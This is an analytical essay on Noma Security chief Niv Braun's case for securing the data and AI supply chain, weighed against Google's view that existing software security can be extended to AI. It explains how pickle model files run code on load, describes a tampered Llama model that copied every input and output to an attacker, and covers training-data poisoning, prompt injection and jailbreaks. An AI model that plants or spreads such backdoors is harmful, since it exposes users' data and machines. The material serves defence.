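# Niv Braun's case for securing the data and AI supply chain

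## Braun's argument: AI teams build with parts that security tools do not inspect

Niv Braun, co-founder and chief executive of the Israeli company Noma Security, argues that companies build AI systems from parts that their security tools never inspect. A team making an AI product uses datasets, models it has often downloaded from strangers, ready-made code packages, and platforms that store data and run training jobs. It does much of this work in notebooks, interactive documents that mix code, its output and notes. Together, these make up the AI supply chain. Braun says that the tools companies bought to check ordinary software do not cover most of it, and that attackers have already found the gap.

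Braun was a security manager in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's cyber unit, and then ran the security products business at the software company Verint, according to SANS's profile *Niv Braun*. He founded Noma in 2023 with Alon Tron, whom he had met in the unit. Both men have ties to the AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security from the non-profit OWASP. SANS calls Braun a "core member", but OWASP's contributor list does not include him, though it credits Tron with "Improved supply chain management". Braun's absence proves little, since the list has 83 names and OWASP's *AI Security Overview* puts the authors' group at over 170.

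Noma came out of stealth on 31 October 2024. Its launch release (Noma, 2024) announced $32 million in funding and a platform for securing the "data and AI lifecycle", Braun's name for collecting and preparing data, training or choosing a model, deploying it and running it. Several outlets reported the full sum as a Series A round, but CTech's *AI security platform Noma raises $25 million Series A* reported that $7 million of it came from an earlier seed round. The company had 20 employees and, by its own account, paying customers that included Fortune 500 companies. Braun sells the kind of product he argues for, and several of his factual claims have no source other than him.

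### What application security covers

Application security, or AppSec, is the practice of finding and blocking flaws in software. It covers four areas. Scanners check the code that a company's own developers write for dangerous patterns, such as a password left in the code. Other tools list the open-source packages that the developers use and compare them with databases of known flaws. A third group checks the system that stores the source code and the automated pipeline (CI/CD) that turns it into a finished product. Once the application is running, testers probe it from outside, and web application firewalls filter the traffic that reaches it.

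Braun uses this list as his template. In a podcast interview, Data Driven's *Niv Braun on AI Security Measures and Emerging Threats* (2025), he said that software developers are told immediately about even the smallest misconfiguration in a build tool and how to fix it. Data scientists and data engineers get no such help, he said, because security teams spent years watching the developers and left the data teams "in the shadow". When large language models arrived, attention turned to the data teams. He said security teams then found a new kind of threat, and also found that nobody had applied the established security basics there.

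### Notebooks

Data scientists' notebook code corresponds to the code that software developers write themselves. In SecurityWeek's *Noma Security Raises $32 Million to Safeguard Gen-AI Applications*, Braun says notebook code goes unscanned because data scientists work differently from software developers and keep their code in different places. The location matters because a company usually attaches its code scanner to the central store where developers submit their work, and a notebook may sit in a Databricks workspace or on somebody's laptop without ever passing through that store.

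*Securing the machine learning supply chain*, by Chainguard, another security vendor, describes how the same habit affects packages. A developer normally keeps a list of the packages a program needs, which a tool can check. A data scientist often types the installation command straight into a notebook cell, without specifying a version, so there is no list to check. The problems Braun lists in notebooks include access keys in plain text, samples of sensitive data, and packages that people installed without much thought. He pointed to a tampered release of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library that people mostly install from notebooks. The release collected secrets from the machines that installed it.

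Braun also finds it paradoxical that the code that gets the least scrutiny runs closest to the most sensitive data. When the podcast's host remarked that he thinks quite differently when writing an application than when working in a notebook, Braun replied that the notebook is usually connected to much more sensitive information than the developer's editor is. A developer can build a payment page with invented customers, but someone who wants to model fraud needs the real transactions.

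Braun said that "nobody" scans notebooks. He was wrong about the market, because SiliconANGLE (2023) had reported more than a year before Noma's launch that a rival, Protect AI, offered a product called NB Defense for vulnerabilities in Jupyter notebooks. His claim may be closer to the truth about common practice. The podcast's host, who had moved from software into data science, said he had never seen anyone scan a notebook.

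### Models from Hugging Face

AI teams reuse models to save work, just as software developers reuse open-source packages. Most of these models come from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can upload a model or a dataset. Many companies route package downloads through an internal mirror that screens them. Braun called these mirrors "completely useless" for models because scanners made for packages cannot read model files. Finding malicious code in a model file requires a different technique.

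The clearest danger comes from pickle, a Python file format that AI developers have long used for models. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. The instructions can call other functions, so whoever makes the file can run code on the computer of whoever opens it. The code runs before anyone has put a question to the model, and the model may work normally afterwards. This danger predates pickle's use in AI and affects other software too. Talk Python, a programming podcast, lists pickle among Python's dangerous defaults for any program that reads untrusted data. But model sharing has made it common to open files from strangers. In September 2025, *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, still called the use of pickle files "a pervasive security issue" and presented a tool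 that lets a pickle file load only outside functions on an approved list.

According to Braun, someone checking such a file has to extract the code from the binary and then judge whether it is safe. The second step is harder, because a command to the operating system or a connection to the internet may be an attack, or it may be how the model fetches a component it needs. Braun does not think data scientists should spend their days on this, and few of them would know how.

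SecurityWeek, summarising Braun's case, reported that existing application security tools had not scanned the models on Hugging Face. That may be true of a company's own tools, but Hugging Face itself runs a scanner called Picklescan. The scanner is not reliable, since ReversingLabs, a security company, found two malicious models that Picklescan had failed to flag.

Safetensors, a newer format than pickle, prevents a model file from running code when it is loaded, because the file contains only the model's numbers and some descriptive data. The podcast's host thought the format worked by digital signature, and Braun did not correct the mistake. Safetensors does not show who made the file, as a signature would.

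Attackers still have two ways in. The first is the program code that often comes with the numbers. Braun said his researchers had found a version of a popular Llama model whose publisher had added a few lines that copied every input and output to the attacker. Its answers were as good as the original's, so users had no reason to suspect it. He did not name the model. KodeKloud, a training company, described another example, which has a public identifier: a 2026 flaw in InstructLab, a framework for training models. One of InstructLab's scripts always allowed code supplied with a downloaded model to run, so a crafted model could take over the machine without a pickle file. The second way is to change the numbers themselves. Someone who tampers with the training data can teach a model to misbehave in chosen circumstances, whatever file format it is stored in. Braun's description of safetensors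 as "much more secure" but "not perfect" is about right.

Some companies have responded by banning Hugging Face. Braun thinks this is the worst choice, because people under pressure to deliver will get around the ban. He also described a head of data science at a Fortune 500 company who expected to lose his job within two years because his teams were downloading models so freely.

### Pipelines and training data

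A data pipeline moves data from where a company collects it to where a model can use it. MLOps tools store, train, deploy and schedule models and data jobs; Braun often names Databricks and Airflow. He compares them to the build tools in ordinary software. These systems go unchecked because data-platform or MLOps staff run them instead of the security team. Those staff tune the settings for performance and have no training in security and no wish for any. The security team cannot see the systems but is still responsible for them.

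Companies that rent everything from a large cloud provider are less exposed than this suggests. ETCentric's *Startup Noma Aims to Secure the Entire Data and AI Lifecycle* (2024) noted that the big providers build security tools into their MLOps services, and that Noma's more likely customers were firms that host their own models, use smaller clouds or want extra protection. Braun answered in Help Net Security's *Securing AI's new frontier* that tools for checking cloud settings had begun to cover AI, but that many components sit elsewhere, on a company's own machines or with an outside software service. He has also said he sees "tons of attacks" on misconfigured Airflow and Databricks installations, but he gave no example.

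Braun's parallel with ordinary software is weakest for sensitive training data, which has no close equivalent there. Legal and privacy departments tell data scientists not to train models on personal details, card numbers or health records, but Braun says nobody can check whether they complied. He gives the example of a large financial technology company where a data scientist trained a model on all the application's transactions without realising it. A code scanner would not have caught this, because the code had no flaw and the breach came from the table it read.

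Such a mistake is hard to undo. Braun pointed out to Help Net Security that an attacker may be able to extract training data from a finished model. Customers also increasingly ask whether a company has trained on their data. To answer them, the company needs lineage, a record of which data went into which model. This is one reason Braun proposes inventories and bills of materials for AI.

### The running model

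The last item is the model in use. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get past the model's restrictions. A web firewall works largely by recognising the form of known attacks, so it can miss these, which can be written as ordinary sentences.

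Braun also argues that this is new because AI models are statistical. He told SecurityWeek that classic software is deterministic, so a given input has a predictable output, whereas asking ChatGPT the same question three times can produce three different answers, and an attacker can exploit that with crafted inputs. The argument has some merit. If nobody can list a model's responses in advance, testing before release cannot settle how it will behave, so somebody has to monitor it in operation. But prompt injection would be possible even without this variation, because a model set to give the same answer every time would still receive its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel, and could still confuse them.

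The argument supports only one part of what Braun sells, the monitoring of prompts and responses at runtime. It does not justify scanning notebooks or inspecting model files, because a pickle file that runs malicious code does so as predictably as any other program. The case for supply-chain security has to rest on the other observations, about file types, storage and separate teams.

Those observations also matter more to some companies than to others. OWASP distinguishes organisations that call a model hosted by a supplier, those that run an outside model on their own systems, and those that train or adapt one. A company in the first group loads no model files and may have no training pipeline, so its supplier is responsible for much of Braun's list. The company still has to secure its prompts, the data it lets the model retrieve and the permissions it grants. Many products combine all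 three arrangements, so OWASP advises recording who is responsible for each component.

Braun also said on the podcast that data scientists already regard a deployed chatbot that gives away cars or medical advice as bad professional work, but don't feel that way about an insecure notebook. By his account, then, AI teams needed the least persuading about runtime security.

### SolarWinds, Log4Shell and the forecast

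In the launch release, Braun said it was "only a matter of time" before AI had its own SolarWinds or Log4Shell. SolarWinds is an American company that makes network management software. In 2020 it emerged that attackers had broken into the system that built its product and added a backdoor to the updates, which thousands of customers then installed as genuine. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was an accidental flaw in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to log their activity. Attackers who could get certain text into the log could make the server run their own code.

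Braun draws separate lessons from SolarWinds and Log4j. He said on Data Driven that the industry learned from SolarWinds that securing code is not enough if the tools that build it are badly configured. The same lesson applies to pipelines and MLOps platforms. Braun traces the SolarWinds attack to misconfigured build tools, though the company itself could not give so definite an account of how the intruders first got in. With Log4j, many organisations spent most of their effort working out where they used the library. A company that does not know which models it runs would face the same search if a popular one were found to be malicious.

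The analogies work well, but the sentence is vague as a forecast. Braun gave no date and did not say how large an incident would have to be, or whether a poisoned code package that happened to hit AI companies would count. Both originals became famous because one compromised or faulty component exposed thousands of organisations at once, and that seems the fairest standard for judging his forecast. The release also contained a more modest claim, that misconfigured pipelines and malicious open-source models were "already" compromising organisations, but it named none of them.

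### How the pitch changed with the audience

The launch release was written to alarm, citing an "urgent need" for a new kind of product. It said the AI lifecycle was "significantly different" from software development and came with "a whole new supply chain". The same day, in an interview with VentureBeat (2024), whose readers buy business technology, Braun instead emphasised the neglect of data teams and the convenience of buying Noma's products together. He said software engineers had tools to help them work securely, while data teams had nothing similar and "were left unprotected". Noma offered three products, for the supply chain, for managing models before release and for runtime defence, and he said 95% of customers took all three.

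Braun gave SecurityWeek a different argument for a single product, saying that security staff needed four tools from four vendors. This seems to conflict with the account of data teams that had no tools. They could both be true if, by 2024, vendors had partly filled the gap he remembered from his army days, and the launch coverage suggests that they had. ETCentric quoted a TechCrunch article that described "an entire cohort of startups" in AI security, including HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Cranium.

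By the time Mirko Zorz published his Help Net Security interview on 4 December 2024, Braun was addressing security professionals in their own terms. Without mentioning SolarWinds, he named the categories of tools he said fall short, including static code analysis and web application firewalls, and discussed governance of who may use which model and on what data.

On Data Driven six weeks later, Braun was speaking to data scientists and had to address their concern about the security department. He said protection must come "without slowing us down". He said "us" although his own career had been in security, and he spoke as one of the data people through most of the conversation. He told them that security was not their top priority and shouldn't be.

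He also said there, unexpectedly given the launch release, that the right approach is to apply the principles the security industry already knows from classic software to data and AI. Two weeks later he appeared on a programme for AppSec specialists, Application Security Weekly's *Security the AI SDLC* (2025), in a segment that Noma sponsored. SC Media introduced it by observing that much of AI security comes down to "boring, but important" topics that AppSec teams have handled for decades. Braun does not contradict himself, because new tools can apply old principles. But a listener who accepted this could still fairly ask why the firms that already sell the old tools should not simply extend them.

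## What he proposes: inventories, AI bills of materials and posture management

Braun proposes that a company first find out what AI it has. He told Help Net Security that visibility is the first step towards governing or protecting AI, and his other proposals depend on it because a company can't check the training data of a model it doesn't know about. Once the company has a list of its models, it can record where each came from and what data went into it. Software can then compare those records with the company's rules.

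### The inventory

An AI inventory lists every model an organisation uses. On Data Driven, Braun included models the company trained itself, open-source models it downloaded, and models that a supplier hosts and the company uses over the internet. He said that a software engineer who adds a call to OpenAI's service to an application has built a large language model into the product, so it belongs on the list. So do image-recognition models and other kinds of AI that predate the current boom.

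These models appear in different places. A model the company trained is usually on its training platform, while a downloaded one may be a file in someone's notebook folder. The call to OpenAI is a line in the application's code, written by a developer who may never have spoken to the data science team. An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM), the machine-readable list of a program's components, normally includes the library that the program uses to contact OpenAI or load models from Hugging Face, but often omits the model itself.

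### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM, adds detail to each entry in the inventory. Braun wants it to record which datasets trained the model and which data the model can reach in production. The production data matters most in retrieval-augmented generation, where an application searches a store of documents and passes the results to the model along with the user's question. A model trained only on public text can still reveal a customer's contract if the application fetches the contract for it.

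The AI-BOM also records the model's lineage, which includes the earlier models and the data it was built from. Few companies train a large model from scratch. They usually download one and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. This produces a new file with a new name, and someone who looks at it later may be unable to tell which model it came from.

Lineage is harder to track for models than for code. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains that developers can track the code that defines a model's structure with the tools they already use. But the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, exist only after training, and developers struggle to track everything that happened to the data used to produce them. The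 guide advises companies to secure the parts they can cover fully and record which parts they can't.

### Posture management

A system's security "posture" is how well it is set up to resist attack. AI security posture management (AI-SPM) software keeps checking AI assets and their settings against rules, so that people can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Israeli AI security startup Noma launches with $32M* (2024), Noma's version builds the inventory and the bill of materials automatically and governs the use of training data. The company's tools also scan for exposed passwords and keys, code flaws and bad settings. Cloud-security vendors sell rival products.

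A rule might forbid access keys in notebooks, or pickle files from outside publishers. Braun told VentureBeat that Noma explains each risk to both security and data teams and gives them the steps to fix it. Not every rule needs the full bill of materials. The software can find a key in a notebook as long as the notebook is on record, but it needs lineage to determine whether a model was trained on medical records. A company can therefore get some of the benefit early, while its records are still poor.

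Braun wants software to enforce the rules as well as report breaches. He told Help Net Security that lineage tracking, combined with detailed policies and automated enforcement, is "the only way" to govern training data. That claim is too strong, because a company can also stop data scientists from opening tables they do not need, as Braun recommends in the same interview. Lineage is most useful where access limits fail, such as when someone has a good reason to read a table but then trains a model on it that should not have that data.

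### A worked example

The table below is illustrative. It shows part of an AI-BOM for an invented insurance company.

| Model | Source | Version | File format | Training data | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-sorter | Downloaded from Hugging Face | 1.2 | Pickle | Unknown | Help desk |
| complaint-sorter | Fine-tuned in-house from text-sorter 1.2 | 3.0 | Safetensors | Customer complaints | Complaints dashboard |
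| fraud-score | Trained in-house from scratch | 7.1 | Pickle | payments_full | Claims payments |
| OpenAI language model | Called over the internet | Named in the call | No file held | Unknown | Policy assistant, which can search customer contracts |

Suppose researchers report that text-sorter 1.2 runs hidden code whenever a program loads it. The security team searches for that name and version and finds that the help desk uses it. The team then searches the source column for models made from text-sorter and finds complaint-sorter, which the complaints dashboard uses. The other two applications do not use the model, so the team can leave them running.

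The two affected applications need different treatment. The help desk loads the malicious file every time it starts, so the team takes it offline and replaces any passwords and keys that its server held. The dashboard is in less immediate danger, because a safetensors file cannot carry the hidden code. But someone had to load text-sorter to fine-tune it, so the code probably ran on the training machine, which also held the customer complaints. The team knows to check that machine because of the lineage entry. If the attacker had also tampered with the weights, complaint-sorter might have inherited the change.

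A real AI-BOM would also store each file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Names and version numbers are not enough, because a publisher can replace a file without changing either.

An insurer without the table would have to search its code, notebooks and servers for text-sorter and ask every team whether it had used the model. Download logs might show who fetched the file, but not which application it ended up in. A search by hash would find exact copies of text-sorter but miss complaint-sorter, because its contents are different. Unless someone remembered how they had made complaint-sorter, the company would probably never connect the two.

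The insurer would also have to ask its suppliers, because software it bought might contain the model. Moyle (2024), in *Are AI BOMs the Future?*, describes this happening with Log4Shell, when companies questioned their suppliers, who had to question their own suppliers, and so on down the chain. The insurer's table covers only what the insurer knows about, so it would shorten this part of the search only if the suppliers kept similar tables and shared them.

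The insurer can use the same table to find models trained on forbidden data. Suppose it bans training on card numbers, and someone has labelled payments_full as containing them. A search for models trained on any table with that label returns fraud-score. The insurer can then withdraw the model and train a replacement on a copy of the data without the card numbers.

One example is Braun's fintech case, in which a data scientist unknowingly trained a model on every transaction. He called it a "crazy big violation" of compliance and security rules, and said that with basic visibility the data scientist would have received an alert. The story rests on his word, since he did not name the company or explain how the mistake was discovered.

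If the story is accurate, it also shows why a company must not build its AI-BOM from forms that data scientists fill in, since a data scientist who does not realise what went into a model will get them wrong. The system that runs the training has to record the entry at the time. According to Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security*, many facts about training data and lineage can be captured reliably only during training or when developers build the model, and capturing them may require changes to training software such as PyTorch. A company that installs an AI-SPM product today may therefore never recover the full history of the models it trained last year.

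### The case against banning Hugging Face

Blocking Hugging Face to keep out malicious models could spare a company much of this work, but Braun expects staff to evade a ban. When the host of Data Driven suggested that people would bring models from home on a thumb drive, Braun agreed and said that developers already bypass internal package mirrors that slow them down. A model brought in on a thumb drive doesn't appear in the download logs, so the company could end up running the same models with a worse inventory.

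A ban has drawbacks even if everyone obeys it. The head of data science who expected to lose his job over Hugging Face told Braun that his teams used much more than the popular Llama models, and that the site's great advantage was the number and variety of its models. Braun also rejected the host's idea of disconnecting a model's machine from the internet. He said the application often needs the connection, as do data scientists, who use it to download models and packages.

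Braun gave no figures on how often staff evade a ban, and he did not discuss an option between banning the site and leaving it open. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), together with agencies from seven other countries, advises companies to keep a registry of model versions that they have verified, tested and approved. A registry lets staff keep using useful models and gives the company part of its inventory. If approval takes weeks, though, it will cause the same friction as a ban. Braun's automated enforcement could cause that friction too. He answered on the podcast that data scientists should download and run what they want, and that Noma should step in only when it detects something suspicious.

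### The limits of a list

A model can be on the list and still be malicious. The insurer had recorded text-sorter correctly long before anyone discovered the hidden code. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which wrote a government specification for AI bills of materials, concedes that such a document is not enough by itself and that companies must connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Braun would not disagree. He presents the AI-BOM as preparation for threats that nobody has yet identified, and Noma has researchers who inspect the models themselves. This is a good but partial reply, because the list does not protect a company that is attacked before anyone finds the malicious code.

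Suppliers may also refuse to provide the information. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, argue for AI-BOMs but admit that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. The gaps will therefore be widest for the most popular models. Friedman and Leiserson propose that companies record each gap as a "known unknown", and hope that this and pressure from customers will make suppliers more open. A customer can also ask for less than full disclosure. In their example, a European company bound by strict privacy law asks for certification that a supplier's datasets meet its requirements, without seeing the details.

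Braun's best reply is that companies often lack this information even about their own models. The fintech company lacked it although no supplier was keeping it secret. The reply is much weaker for a business that trains no models and only calls one from OpenAI.

Lists also go out of date as teams retrain models and change datasets. Some datasets change so often that Friedman and Leiserson suggest identifying them by date instead of by version number. AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with other software, are even harder to track. An agent may start up for a single job, use several outside tools and then disappear, so a list of components cannot show what it was doing at a given moment. Braun proposes having software maintain the list, which is the strongest argument for buying a product instead of keeping a spreadsheet. But the software only covers the systems it is connected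 to, so it can miss a model on an unmanaged laptop.

Experience with SBOMs is also discouraging. Moyle, the chief information security officer of Drake Software, wrote in the ISACA Journal in July 2024 that the complexity of creating, using and managing SBOMs had slowed their adoption. He thought most organisations outside regulated fields such as medical devices probably did not use them in their security programmes. He also thought AI-BOMs might be years away from general use, citing the US Army, which had considered requiring them from contractors but settled for something closer to a data sheet.

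SBOMs have become more established since then. Friedman and Leiserson cite a tracker that listed 88 related standards and regulations in June 2026, and they know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI-BOMs for its own use. But Chickowski (2026), writing for Dark Reading, still described adoption of AI-BOMs as "largely aspirational" in May. Braun could answer that a company benefits from its own list even if no one else keeps one, as the insurer did when it searched for text-sorter. That would address the difficulty of exchanging lists between companies, but not the labour of making and maintaining them, which Moyle also blamed.

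### Standards and government guidance in 2026

The file formats for AI-BOMs already exist. Most organisations that exchange SBOMs use either CycloneDX, which OWASP develops, or SPDX, a project of the Linux Foundation. Friedman and Leiserson report that both can now describe models and datasets, including their origins, lineage and licences. CycloneDX added its machine-learning bill of materials, or ML-BOM, in June 2023, more than a year before Noma's launch. In Friedman and Leiserson's view, companies lack agreement on which fields everyone should fill in.

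On 12 May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, including the US agency CISA, tried to supply this by publishing *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements* with the European Commission. It contains 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the record itself, the AI system, its models, datasets, infrastructure and security, and measures of its performance. The list includes much of what Braun asks for. The elements for a dataset include its origin and whether it holds personal, financial or medical data, so an insurer that followed the list would have the information it needed to catch fraud-score. The elements for a model include its hash. The agencies put a model's lineage in its general description, alongside its abilities and limitations, though a separate field can record that one component derives from another.

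The G7 elements are voluntary, and Friedman and Leiserson doubt that an optional list can serve as a minimum. They also find some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They complain that the agencies did not develop the list through the open process that won industry support for SBOMs. In their own shorter proposal, they list the origin and lineage of datasets among the fields that need more work before anyone can standardise them. This is awkward for Braun, because a company would use those fields to check whether an outside dataset contained something it should not.

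Ordinary SBOMs remain necessary. On 29 July 2026 CISA and its foreign partners updated the general requirements in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). In its edition, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises organisations to start with these elements for any software and notes that AI systems may need more.

The most direct official support for Braun's remedy comes from the eight-country guidance that also recommends a model registry. The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published the guidance in October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. The agencies tell organisations to "require and maintain" an AI-BOM and an SBOM, "or equivalent documentation". They are more cautious about AI security tools, a category that includes products from Noma and its rivals. They suggest that companies consider such tools, including model scanners, but warn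 that their effectiveness can be hard to verify and that buyers should assess it themselves.

European law may do more than any of this advice to make companies keep such records. Friedman and Leiserson note that the EU's AI Act calls for technical documentation on training datasets and where they came from, although it does not require an AI-BOM as such. In June, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) noted that the G7 list is voluntary, while parallel duties under the Act would be binding once in effect. It suggested that following the list could help companies meet some of those duties.

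### Noma's part in the standards

Braun said on Data Driven that he was helping to build an official OWASP framework for AI bills of materials, but he did not name it. He recommended the OWASP AI Exchange a few minutes later, but that is not a format for bills of materials. The most likely candidate is CycloneDX, which uses the term "ML-BOM", as Braun did with Help Net Security. However, CycloneDX's ML-BOM had already been out for a year and a half, and he described a framework that was still being built. He may have meant one of two other OWASP efforts that Friedman and Leiserson mention, the AIBOM Project and a separate initiative within the GenAI Project.

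In its launch release, Noma Security (2024) also said that it had contributed to policy on AI security, "including informing guidelines like NIST SP 800-218A", the US government guide by Booth and colleagues published in July 2024. The guide acknowledges the organisations and individuals who sent in comments, and the speakers and attendees who made suggestions at a workshop that January, but it does not name any company. Noma existed by then and could have contributed in either way. A single comment would make its statement true, so the claim is plausible but gives little indication of how much influence the company had.

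## The opposing view: existing security practice can be extended to AI

Google holds that companies can secure AI mostly by extending the methods they already use for software. Chuvakin (2025) wrote in *Same same but also different*, a guide from Google Cloud's security office, that AI development is similar enough to ordinary software development that existing measures "should readily adapt to AI". If that is right, a company has little need for a separate discipline of AI security or a product like Noma's.

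### Google's plan: treat training as a build

Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) set out Google's plan in detail in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*. They treat training a model as a kind of "build", the process that turns source code and outside packages into a finished program in ordinary software. Training takes in datasets, the training library and the code that defines the model's structure, and produces the model. A software team needs to know what went into a build, in case a part turns out to be faulty, and to be sure that nobody has tampered with the result. A team training a model has the same two needs, with datasets as a new kind of ingredient.

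Google wants publishers to sign their models so that tampering can be detected. A publisher uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from a file, and anyone can then check whether the file has changed. Hugging Face already offered signing with an older system, GPG, but few publishers used it, probably because looking after the keys was a chore. Google recommends Sigstore, a free service whose keys expire shortly after signing, so publishers don't have to look after them. A model hub can check the signature and label the model's page, but users should still check it themselves in case an attacker has taken over the hub.

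To track what goes into each model, Google wants a signed record of how the model was made, which it calls provenance. Unlike an SBOM, provenance also covers which system made the software and with which tools. The training system has to write the record itself, so that the person who started the job cannot alter it. Google's format for this is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework it published in 2021. Google based SLSA on its internal rules that stop any single employee from changing code in production. The levels get stricter as they go up, so a team can start with the easy ones.

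Google applies the same idea to data. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend that anyone who cleans or relabels a dataset save the result as a new dataset, with its own record and a link to the original. Google also keeps an internal catalogue that gives every version of a dataset or model a unique identifier and describes what the data contains. Once a company has such records, software can check them before anyone puts a model into use or trains another model from it.

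The insurer in the earlier example could use this plan for complaint-sorter, the model it made from text-sorter. It would first check text-sorter's signature. During fine-tuning, the training system would record the hash of text-sorter and the version of the complaints dataset, then sign the record and the new model. The dashboard's server would load only models with a valid signature and an acceptable record, so it would detect if an employee had secretly changed the weights.

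The signature on text-sorter would show only who published the model and that nobody had changed it since. A publisher who hid malicious code in a model could still sign it. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore advise companies to treat outside publishers as untrusted, and they are looking for ways to let publishers prove how they trained a model.

Much of this resembles Braun's AI-BOM, and the Google paper also calls for an accurate inventory of models. The paper prefers not to adopt a separate ML-BOM, arguing that SLSA can hold the same supply-chain information and that a model card, the public description that comes with a model, usually has the rest. It says this position may change.

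Chainguard, which sells tools for securing the software supply chain, says more bluntly than Google that the way to secure machine learning is "the same way we secure the software supply chain". It imagines a company that has done everything right with its software, but where a data scientist loads weights from the internet into a notebook with a live connection to a production database, and attackers steal customers' financial data. Its remedies include signatures, bills of materials, and sandboxes that limit what code can do. It also wants data scientists to work on anonymised, read-only copies of databases. Such copies would address much of Braun's worry about notebooks and sensitive data without scanning notebooks, though some projects need details that anonymising removes.

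Chainguard concedes that data science tools are immature and that some may need special versions for machine learning. It estimates that data science operations are about a decade behind software engineering. These points are consistent with Braun's argument.

### Signing in practice

Parts of Google's plan are now in place. In April 2025 Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer announced the first stable software library for signing models, according to Slashdot's *Open Source Coalition Announces 'Model-Signing' with Sigstore*. The Linux Foundation's security group, OpenSSF, has described a trial of Sigstore signing with Kaggle, a model hub that Google owns. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

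Publishers on open hubs have been slower. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that they rarely sign a whole release, including the templates and settings files that come with the weights. An attacker can change those files without invalidating the signature. The altered Llama model that Braun described would have passed a check of its weights, because the attacker added code around the weights without changing them.

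### Where Braun and Google disagree

On Data Driven, Braun recommended applying these principles to data and AI teams. But he and Google disagree about whether a company's current tools and security staff can reach the places where those teams work.

Much of Google's own paper supports Braun on this point. Chaudhuri and colleagues admit that people often train models in a series of improvised steps, across several systems, without recording them in one place. Datasets can change without getting a new version number. Because training is expensive, some tools let people feed new data or code into a job that is already running, which gives attackers more ways in. Google has also found it difficult to add provenance to training workflows after the fact.

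Google can overcome some of this because it controls its own infrastructure. Its build service signs ordinary software automatically, and it is exploring whether it can work out what went into a model from its existing logs of who read which data. A company whose data scientists work on laptops, Databricks and two rented clouds may have no such logs, or may have them split across those four places. The catalogue could have caught the problem in Braun's fintech case, since a dataset's entry lists its contents and staff can request compliance approval through it, but only if someone had already entered the transactions table. The paper is therefore good evidence that the principles apply to AI, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary company can apply them with what it already has.

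Signing has limits even at Google. If an attacker corrupts a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training), a restarted job could continue from the bad copy. Signing every checkpoint would prevent this, but signing such large files can cause delays, and Google's library leaves the option off by default. The strictest SLSA levels also require isolation that is hard to provide for long jobs on specialised chips.

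Some researchers think missing tools are only part of the difficulty. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that conventional defences are insufficient for AI, partly because training is not deterministic. A software team can check a program by rebuilding it and comparing the results, but two runs of the same training job may produce different weights. A model can also be derived from several earlier models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds that SLSA and Sigstore largely do not address data lineage and how models behave in use.

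These objections apply to using the old frameworks unchanged, which Google does not propose. Chuvakin himself warns against copying risk models from ordinary software, and Chaudhuri and colleagues want to extend SLSA to data. But in March 2026, almost two years after Google's paper, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* still called a framework that joins the two "an open challenge", and companies that train their own models needed something in the meantime.

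### Who should supply the protection

Even if companies need new tools, they might get them from a security vendor they already use, such as Wiz, which sells software that checks companies' cloud systems. According to Hackread's *Understanding Wiz’s Approach to Securing the AI Supply Chain*, the product finds models, training data and pipelines across a company's clouds and compiles AI-BOMs. It then links these assets to information about networks and user accounts. A badly configured notebook server is far more urgent if it is open to the internet and its account can read the customer database, and a cloud-security product is well placed to detect both problems.

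The article reads like promotion, but it concedes that no single platform can protect the whole AI supply chain. It lists model poisoning and regulatory compliance among the things Wiz does not cover.

Braun told Help Net Security that much of a company's AI is outside the cloud and needs "bespoke" tools. This was a strong answer to products that checked only cloud settings, but it has weakened because the big vendors now cover AI outside the cloud too. *Akamai launches agent security for enterprise AI tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the internet infrastructure company Akamai launched a product that finds AI agents on Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce platforms, as well as agents that companies built elsewhere. Wiz had launched an AI security agent two weeks earlier, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz AI Security Agent Launches to Find Hidden Enterprise AI Risks*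 (2026).

Other large vendors have bought a specialist. In July 2025, Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security companies, completed its purchase of Protect AI, a rival that had a notebook scanner before Noma launched. Protect AI's founder, Ian Swanson, tells a story much like Braun's in Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026). While running Amazon's AI cloud business, he saw no security company working on the particular risks of AI, so he started one. He says Palo Alto took two and a half months to integrate Protect AI's products into its own.

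Swanson also says that security chiefs typically guess they have 100 to 150 models in use, when "the real answer is tens of thousands". He has an obvious reason to quote a large number. If he is even roughly right, Braun was right to begin with an inventory, but a company can now buy one from its firewall vendor. The vendor's acquisition suggests that the skills were specialised enough to be worth buying, but not that customers need a specialist company.

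Braun's other argument is convenience. He complained to SecurityWeek about needing four vendors. Glilot Capital, one of Noma's investors, makes the case more fully in *One Platform to Solve all Current & Future AI Security Risks*. It argues that security departments lack the staff to run many systems, and that separate systems produce many findings with no shared context, so people waste time on false alarms.

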